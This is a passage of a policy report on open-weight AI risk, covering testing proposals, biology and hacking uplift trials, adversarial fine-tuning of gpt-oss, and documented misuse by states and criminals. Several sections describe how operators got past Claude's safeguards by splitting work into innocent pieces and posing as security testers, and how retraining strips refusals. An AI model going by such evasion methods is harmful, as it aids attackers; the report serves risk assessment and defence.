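Two proposals from August 2026 would enforce such tests by controlling access to the American market. Both followed the July release of Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends assessing every model, American or foreign, open or closed, for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Only models that passed could enter the market, and a regulator could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw.

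Daniel Remler, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, favours a more gradual approach in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The US government would first test Chinese models and publish the results. It would then develop standards for any model that cloud companies and government buyers could adopt. The Commerce Department could also use the test results as evidence for barring American firms from hosting particular Chinese models. Remler estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

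Remler is worried partly about the models themselves, and the standards would test them for hidden backdoors, vulnerability to hijacking and agreement with Chinese government positions. He thinks no current Chinese model would come close to passing. Such tests would protect Americans who use a model much more than Americans who are attacked with one, because a ransomware gang abroad can download Kimi K3 even if American hosts are barred from offering it. A hosting ban would mainly hinder criminals who need to rent American computing power to run such a large model, and they could look for it in another country.

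### Foreign publishers, altered models and slow repairs

An American test cannot stop a Chinese company from putting weights online. Supporters of conditional access reply that China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to pass a content review before offering their models to the Chinese public, so it could hardly object in principle to a safety test. Moonshot also wants income from hosting, so its licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement before commercial use. The United States therefore has some leverage over a developer that wants American customers, but none over one that mainly wants its model to spread.

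An agreement between governments would reach further. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that a neutral standards body set the tests for both countries' models. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that a Chinese AI safety framework already lists help with weapons of mass destruction as a key concern, and argues that China could copy testing rules from California, New York and the European Union. Shared concerns make such rules conceivable, but both governments would still have to trust a neutral tester with their companies' best models.

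Testing is useful even when the publisher ignores it, because anyone can examine weights that are already public. American and British government testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days. The assessment came too late to keep the model from anyone, but it showed defenders how capable a tool attackers had just acquired.

A model can also become more dangerous after it passes testing, because users can remove its safeguards, train it on new data or connect it to better software. Aspen Digital cites the engineer Niels Provos, who reproduced some of Mythos's findings with widely available Claude models by giving them a better "harness", the software that connects a model to tools and memory. The weights hadn't changed, so a test of the models alone would have missed the improvement.

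Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that testers of open models must assume that the built-in safeguards will fail. Testers can go further and try to make the model as harmful as possible, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. They can't try techniques that nobody has invented yet, so a regulator would have to set the limit for release below the level of capability it considers dangerous. The lower the limit, the greater the number of useful models that would be held back. If retesting after release shows that a hosted model is dangerous, the provider can withdraw it, but for models that people have already downloaded, retesting can only give defenders a warning.

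Slow repairs are the hardest problem for Toner's strategy. In June 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that one Chinese open-weight model was only four to seven months behind the frontier, and many water companies could not replace their control systems in that time. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent terrible attacks. She still thinks that using the time well is a better aim than trying to restrict access indefinitely, and she would support limited delays to gain more time. But a delay helps only if somebody uses it to strengthen defences, so someone who doubts that governments will pay for vaccines and new control systems before an attack has reason to prefer withholding the weights for as long as possible.

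## How much AI models add to an attacker's abilities

Supporters and opponents of open release disagree about how much models add to what attackers can already do with search engines, textbooks and older tools. In biology, researchers have tested this by giving volunteers a task and measuring whether a model helps. So far, models have helped novices a lot with written questions but only modestly, if at all, with laboratory work. In cybersecurity, researchers mostly test models working alone, and the best hosted ones can now complete long attacks on undefended networks without human guidance.

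### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much using a model improves a person's ability to do a task. To measure it, researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they have in mind, usually novices standing in for a lone individual or a small group. They randomly assign some to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had access to a model.

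Random assignment keeps the more able or motivated volunteers from ending up mostly in one group. A trial can't measure marginal risk without the internet-only group, because a model can seem dangerous merely by repeating what anyone could look up.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so the volunteers instead write a plan for experts to grade, answer hard questions, or do laboratory work with harmless materials.

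Researchers often report the result as a risk ratio, which is the success rate of the group with AI models divided by the success rate of the group without them. A ratio of 1 means no difference. They also give a 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data. If that range includes 1, the result is called "null".

A null result is strong evidence that a model made little difference only if the estimate is precise. If the interval for the ratio of success rates with and without the model runs from 0.9 to 1.1, the model almost certainly made little difference, but an interval from 0.2 to 3 means it could have tripled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Even a precise null result applies only to the people, models and tasks in the trial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that people increasingly cite these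 trials in decisions about releasing models, although the methods are still immature and reports often leave out how the testers worked.

### Plans and written questions

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024) describes an early exercise in which 15 small teams played non-state actors planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. On a nine-point scale, teams with one model averaged 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other averaged 0.56 points lower. Chance could easily explain both differences, and experts judged none of the plans viable.

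With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that a team of experienced language-model users, added by RAND partway through, scored almost twice as high as the corresponding ordinary teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants also found at most a mild gain, which chance could explain.

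Those models are long out of date. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Access to models from the first half of 2025 raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The reported figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87) compares odds, which are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The percentage of right answers rose by a factor of about three and a half.

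On a test about work with dangerous human pathogens, novices with models scored 41 percent, novices without them scored 10 percent, and experts with only the internet scored 31 percent. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time.

The trial has a weakness that isn't apparent from its headline number: the comparison with experts depends on only ten volunteers, whom the researchers didn't assign at random. These ten had no science or engineering background, and they took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between having models and not having them. The 47 participants with such backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each.

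In one task, models made no clear difference. Participants without models scored 58 percent, and those with them scored 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of the benefit, because a model would have helped mainly by finding that paper. Some models also refused to help, and the instructions to participants accidentally left out a section, so this is only weak evidence.

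Two other findings are more worrying. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them, which suggests people could get more out of the same models with practice. About 90 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards, even though the models were hosted.

Planning an attack takes more than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports the largest recent test of planning, with 527 participants. Most had taken at least one relevant university-level course, but none had finished a degree in the field. Some wrote a plan with the help of an unreleased model, some wrote one with only the internet, and some wrote one with only the internet and then revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without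 knowing who had used the model.

Gupta and colleagues found no "material" uplift among the 139 people assigned to biology. The model provided material uplift for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material. Amazon then trained the model against the relevant requests and updated its filters. Afterwards the uplift fell below the threshold, but someone with the model's weights could undo both fixes.

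The finding of "no material uplift" doesn't show that the model was useless for biology. Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one. A model that was excellent at getting beginners started but poor at improving their drafts would therefore have been recorded as providing no material uplift. Amazon set the rule before collecting the data, which is good practice.

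Developers' in-house trials tend to be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's trials of its 2025 models, which found notable uplift in planning to acquire biological weapons and contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. They criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

In November 2026 the American start-up Reflection AI published a trial of Beam, its first open-weight model, in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85 percent of that group's total.

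Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material help to novices, but the trial can't establish that because it had no internet-only group. It does show that most beginners made little or no progress in an afternoon, even with a strong open model. For terrorism risk, though, the person who scored 56 may matter more than the other 19, because an attack needs only one capable person and an average is a poor measure of how the most capable volunteers did. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the person who scored 56 needed Kimi K3.

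### Laboratory work

An attacker with a good plan still needs the skill to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with practical laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

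The tasks used a harmless virus and resembled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

Four people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result doesn't show whether models helped, because the interval is wide enough that they could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

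The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. So few people succeeded that a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

In the group with models, 69 percent grew cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They also did it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people with models than without reached the step. They then combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how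 few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Together, the findings suggest a modest benefit and make a huge one unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

The benefit was small partly because models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating them. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them increasingly believed they were missing out.

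Scientists call skills of this kind tacit knowledge, know-how that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down the steps for making viruses. From these cases they identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that language models can describe it in words.

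One successful bomber shows that an amateur can overcome the barrier, but not how many others tried and failed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than nine in ten participants failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, whether or not they had a model. But one result supports Brent and McKelvey. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher, so some of the knowledge was apparently less tacit than the experts thought.

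The trial was easier than a real attempt in one important way, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It was harder in other ways, because a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help.

### From a trial result to expected attacks

A risk ratio doesn't say how much danger a model adds. That also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how often they would succeed anyway. If *N* novices try each year, each succeeds with probability *s* without a model, and a model multiplies that probability by *r*, then the expected number of successful attacks changes by

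*N* × *s* × (*r* − 1).

For *r*, the table uses the middle value and both ends of the interval from Hong and colleagues' estimate for the core laboratory tasks. The figure for *s*, one in 1,000, is invented. It is much lower than the success rate in the trial because a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid the police and spread the virus. The calculation assumes that models don't affect those other steps.

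| Attempts a year | Expected successes without a model | Change if *r* = 0.69 | Change if *r* = 1.32 | Change if *r* = 2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | −0.0031 | +0.0032 | +0.0135 |
| 100 | 0.1 | −0.031 | +0.032 | +0.135 |
| 1,000 | 1 | −0.31 | +0.32 | +1.35 |

At the middle estimate, the model causes one extra successful attack about every 310 years if ten people try each year, but about every three years if 1,000 try. Both figures use the same trial result, so two officials who accept all of Hong and colleagues' data could still disagree a hundredfold about the danger if they disagree about how many people would try.

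A model might also raise the number of attempts. Righetti assumed that a capable model would double the number made by people without a doctorate in biology. If ten attempts a year became 20 and *r* were 1.32, expected successes would rise from 0.01 to about 0.026. That increase is about five times as large as the one from improved skills alone. Doubling the attempts would double the expected successes even if the model didn't improve anyone's chances. An uplift trial can't detect a rise in attempts, since researchers recruit the volunteers and tell them what to attempt.

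### Hacking

For cyberattacks, government testers instead give a model tools and a target and see how far it gets on its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, according to *AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute uses 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty and two "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that a model must take over through a long series of steps.

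In AISI's May 2026 results, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and the other, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models with confidence, because six successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 percent, and three with a rate from about 7 to 65 percent. But both models can clearly carry out the whole attack some of the time, and a criminal who fails can usually try again.

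AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in expert working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon at 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the newer one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend, and were starting to exceed what AISI's tests could measure.

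The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scores models on a scale that accounts for the difficulty of each task. A 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved 20 percent of tasks of a certain difficulty would then solve about 71 percent. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, the Chinese model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model when it came out.

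These scores measure what a model can do, not uplift, because none of the tests compares people who have a model with people who don't. For an unskilled criminal, capability and uplift may be nearly the same. If a model can take over a network by itself, someone who could never have done so gains nearly all of that ability. An intelligence service already has the skills, so it gains mainly speed and scale.

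The ranges are also easier than most real targets. AISI's simulated networks are small and have no defenders, and the model starts with a foothold inside. A model that succeeds there might trigger a security alert on a bank's network within minutes. The results apply more directly to the neglected systems that worried IST's respondents, though an attacker would still have to break in first.

The scores developers report have risen just as fast. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that its best score on a set of hacking puzzles rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. By August 2026 the company was warning that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "critical", the top level of OpenAI's risk scale, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical'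 hacking capabilities* (2026). Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes companies building more realistic tests because puzzles like these no longer show how the best models behave against a real network.

Open-weight models still fail most hard hacking challenges. Reflection AI ran Beam and other open-weight models on 50 private challenges, and the two best models solved 31 each. No model solved more than six of the 14 hard challenges, and only one solved the single expert-level challenge. Reflection AI used general-purpose software to run the models and acknowledges that better software could raise the scores materially.

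### What an attacker could make of an open model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes OpenAI's 2025 test of how much harmful retraining could add to the abilities of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but who could not build such a model from scratch. That describes a state or a very well-funded criminal group, but anyone could use the retrained model if the attacker published it.

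OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused them. This did little damage to its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version, which had access to a web browser, on biology problems, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat the hosted model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. On four tests run by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than an open model from DeepSeek that could also browse the web. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

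Extra training barely helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. No version completed any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many tries might be practical for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network would probably get caught long before making them.

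OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, because OpenAI did not retrain those models in the same way. On the other hand, the researchers used simple tools and fairly small sets of training data, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. The larger problem is that the model dates from August 2025. The test showed that retraining could not make it good at hacking, but that result can't be extended to the much stronger open models that developers have published since.

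*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers should treat worst-case retraining as a necessary step before any open release. Reflection AI, however, relied mainly on comparing Beam with 12 other open-weight models, each used with its developer's recommended settings, and concluded that Beam added no material risk. All 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent on a test of work with dangerous pathogens, while expert biologists had a median score below 31 percent.

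Reflection AI also reported that Beam refused 65 percent of high-risk biology requests, the second-best result among the 13 models compared. This matters when people use Beam unmodified, but retraining could probably remove those refusals, as it did with gpt-oss. The comparison covered only unmodified models, so it doesn't measure how much Beam could do if an attacker also trained it for high-risk biology work.

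### Trials that would settle the question

A new laboratory trial would need to be much larger to give a clear answer about novices. If 6.6 percent of people succeed with only the internet, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is around four times as many as in Hong and colleagues' trial, where each participant spent eight weeks in a laboratory.

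Recruiting people with some training would make the trial cheaper and more informative. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university-level biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues saw no sign that more experienced participants gained more, but nearly all their participants were novices. People with some training would also complete the tasks more often, so each participant would provide more information. If 30 percent succeeded without a model, a trial with about 160 people in each group could detect a rise to 45 percent. People with some training may also be closer to those defence officials should worry about, since someone serious about biological weapons could take a few courses first.

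Trials also need to test current models. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, and by then developers had replaced most of the models in it. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. To inform decisions about open release, such a trial would need an internet-only group, a group with the best hosted model, and a group with an open-weight model whose safeguards the researchers had already removed. If the two groups with models did equally well, and much better than the internet-only group, the case for withholding weights would be considerably stronger. If trained people with a current open model did no better than those with a search engine, it would be hard to justify withholding that model because of biological risk.

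## What states, criminals and armed groups have done with AI models

Unlike trials with volunteers, records of misuse show what some spies, soldiers and criminals have done with AI models. States and criminals have used both hosted and open-weight models. The evidence on armed groups is mostly about propaganda and drones, and it rarely identifies a model.

### Who can see misuse

Developers can report the misuse they find in the logs of their hosted models, but they have no logs of what people do with downloaded models. Outsiders learn of that use only if investigators recover traces from a victim's network, police seize the user's computer, or the user writes about the work, as Chinese military researchers often do.

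This can badly distort a count. Suppose spies and criminals run 200 campaigns in a year, half with hosted models and half with downloaded open-weight models. Developers catch 40 of the hosted campaigns, and investigators trace five of the other 100 to an open-weight model. Open-weight models would then account for 11 percent of the 45 known cases, but 50 percent of all campaigns.

Developers also catch careless users more easily than careful ones, and they choose which cases to publish. Public records of military AI are biased in a different way, because armed forces don't disclose their most secret projects.

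The cases also differ in how far the users got. A refused request, a research paper, a purchase notice and a stolen database all show interest in AI, but only the stolen database shows that an attack succeeded.

### China's armed forces

In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early open-weight Llama model from the American company Meta. They trained the model, which had 13 billion weights, further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to process intelligence and answer questions relevant to operational decisions. Meta's licence banned military use, but the company could do little more than object.

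ChatBIT was a research project, and nobody has shown that Chinese forces used it in operations. Its developers wrote that it outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. Meta replied that one outdated model mattered little compared with China's own investment in AI.

Chinese military researchers have also used hosted American models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found widespread distillation. Researchers in Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model to run entirely within military networks. At the North University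 of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a system that monitors social media.

Both American models were small or old by the time of the review, so a developer that guards only its newest model would miss this kind of use. Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't sell access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. The most warlike projects in the review were a navigation and targeting aid for drones and a target-recognition model tested in simulated operations at sea. For both, researchers used distillation to fit a model onto small military hardware, but AsiaOne doesn't name an American model as the source of either.

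The purchasing records are more recent, and they name Chinese models. Two committees of the US House of Representatives collected them for a report in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five notices:

| Notice | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models that it could adapt on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
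| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| May 2026 | Help with developing software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with writing and checking medical records and with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A training range for hackers, with support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | DeepSeek |

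The notices show what the military wanted to buy, not what it received or how well the systems worked. The committees identified no live operation in which Chinese forces had used DeepSeek. But in several notices the military sought models that run locally, the same feature that attracts American generals to open weights.

These records don't establish that the Chinese military got access to the models because they were published. A Chinese developer could also supply the military with a model it had never published. The committees looked at one developer's relationship with the military in an annex on Zhipu, which is known abroad as Z.ai and makes the GLM models. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence,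 cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

They had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence writing, that phrase usually means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated for a firmer judgement. The report doesn't describe what the visitors discussed. They might have been arranging joint work on hacking, buying office software or checking the company's security. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have stronger evidence than they published.

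The Chinese cases weaken one argument for withholding American weights. In 2024 military researchers had reason to build on Llama, but by 2026 military buyers were asking for Chinese models by name. These buyers would lose little if American companies stopped publishing weights. The distillation papers give American developers a stronger reason to watch their hosted models, although several of their examples involve long-outdated models.

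### State hacking campaigns

In November 2025 Anthropic drew on its own logs to publish the most detailed account of a state using AI to break into networks. It reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The operators got around the safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decisions. Some of the passwords in Claude's results didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

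The group used a hosted model, and the developer eventually detected the campaign and banned the accounts, but the group had already broken into some networks. Monitoring shortened the campaign and produced a public record that wouldn't exist if the group had used a downloaded model.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, malware that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. Once on a computer, it used a version of Qwen, an open-weight model, to write commands for collecting information about the machine and copying documents. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

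The malware sent its requests to Hugging Face, which hosted the open-weight model Qwen as an online service. It did not contain the model itself, which would have made it enormous. Investigators identified the model from the address in the malware.

Western companies and agencies compiled most of these reports, which also shapes the public record. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. American and British intelligence services presumably use AI in their operations too, but they have no reason to publish the details, and American developers have little reason to expose them.

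### Criminals with automated hacking tools

Criminals were using hosted models for whole operations by the summer of 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal then threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped break into the networks, choose what to steal and write the ransom notes, and some of these tasks would normally have taken a team.

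In the autumn of 2026, attacks of this kind became much more common. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about "agentic offensive frameworks" in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). These programs connect a model to hacking tools and let it work in a loop, scanning a target, trying something, reading the result and trying again. Security companies use them to test their clients' defences with permission. The frameworks come without a model, so the user has to connect one.

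The UK's cyber agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It blamed the wide availability of the frameworks together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission. The developer can still see the requests, but if the account belongs to the reseller, it can't see who is behind them.

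The agency gave no figures for how many attackers used open-weight models and how many used resellers. This matters for policy because attackers can substitute one for the other. If no open-weight models existed, some of these attackers would presumably pay a reseller. They would face higher prices and sudden bans, which would stop some of them and slow others down. Nobody knows how many would give up, so nobody can say how many attacks open release has caused.

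The attackers gained speed, persistence and low cost, but few new abilities. The agency found that they exploited no new weaknesses and that their tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. An AI agent can search an entire network, learn immediately from a failed attempt, and run cheaply on many targets. Its bursts of activity are easy to detect, but the agency warned that later frameworks might be stealthier. The agency thought good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

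This fits the expectation of IST's cybersecurity respondents that criminals would mostly exploit neglected systems. It is also a reason for caution about the AI Security Institute's test results, because the institute's simulated networks had no defenders to notice the noise.

Three weeks earlier, at the launch of its annual review on 3 November, the same British agency had sounded less certain. Officials said that discoveries of new software flaws had surged, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise correspondingly, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses more often without touching the new flaws that models such as Mythos have found. The attacks seen so far are therefore weak evidence about what criminals will do once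 they can find new flaws themselves.

### The ARTEX framework

ARTEX, a free, open-source tool released in July 2026, was the framework that worried officials most. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes a November alert in which the FBI found that ARTEX "significantly reduces the time required to chain attack techniques". The FBI said both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. ARTEX was also reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

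On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) widened the bureau's warning to cover similar tools. The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order that directs US agencies to use it for AI, so it doesn't mean that the attackers had an unheard-of model. The FBI reported campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. It said the attackers used AI at many stages, from scouting a network to taking data out of it.

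People still choose the targets and supervise the work. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the attackers or their victims and announced no arrests. That week CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and critical infrastructure. The warnings are good evidence that such attacks are happening, but they give little idea of how many succeeded or how much damage they did.

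It is hard to learn which model an attacker used. The FBI's advice for spotting ARTEX includes looking for numbered file names, accounts created within seconds, and the word "artex" in the label a program sends when it contacts a website. These signs identify the ARTEX framework, but an investigator could find all of them without learning whether the attacker used a hosted model or a downloaded one.

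People seem to have kept installing ARTEX from other copies after it disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October. They could do the same with the weights of a withdrawn model. Crawls of the internet up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596, or nine in ten, were first seen after the removal, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Some panels belong to researchers and security testers, and some may have been running before a crawler found them.

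An attack on South Korean banks is one of the few recent crimes for which reports name the model family. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, citing public reports, wrote that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes weights but also sells access to its models online, so knowing that an attacker used a DeepSeek model isn't enough to tell whether they ran it privately or left logs with a provider.

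### The Binance theft

North Korea's hackers are hard to classify because they work for a state and steal money. The FBI blamed them for the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, The Record reported. Binance investigated and found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

That could make it the costliest AI-assisted crime so far, but the description may overstate AI's role. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool belonged to Binance and was the only novelty in the attack. The other steps needed no AI. On this reading, the thieves exploited a tool that the victim had installed, as they might have hijacked any program with broad access to the company's systems.

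If Segal is right, restrictions on publishing weights would have made no difference, because Binance would have been exposed whether its tool ran on a hosted or an open-weight model. The theft is better evidence that companies should limit what their own AI agents can access than that open models have given attackers new abilities.

### Armed groups and lone attackers

African governments worry most about insurgents acquiring AI, but there is much less public evidence of armed groups using AI than of hackers using it. UNIDIR has called the risks of AI spreading "relatively underexplored", and Lopez Conte says the risks from open-source AI are growing.

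Propaganda is the best-documented use. Tran (2024) recounts in *Leveling the Battlefield* that, after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, groups backed by Iran spread fabricated footage and images made with generative AI. Tran doesn't identify the models. The groups could have used open-weight image generators, which were already free to download, or ones hosted by companies. These cases provide little evidence about whether armed groups can use AI for harder tasks, because making a picture to influence people is much easier than carrying out an attack.

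JISS (2025), an Israeli think tank, reports that drug cartels in Latin America are adopting cyber and AI capabilities to fight local security forces. "AI capabilities" could mean anything from a translation app to a drone that follows a target, and these have quite different policy implications.

An older UN report, summarised in Business Standard's *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'*, found that terrorists were interested in AI and experimenting with it, but found no confirmed use in an attack. That can no longer be assumed of lone attackers. In January 2025 a serving American soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and police said the soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings.

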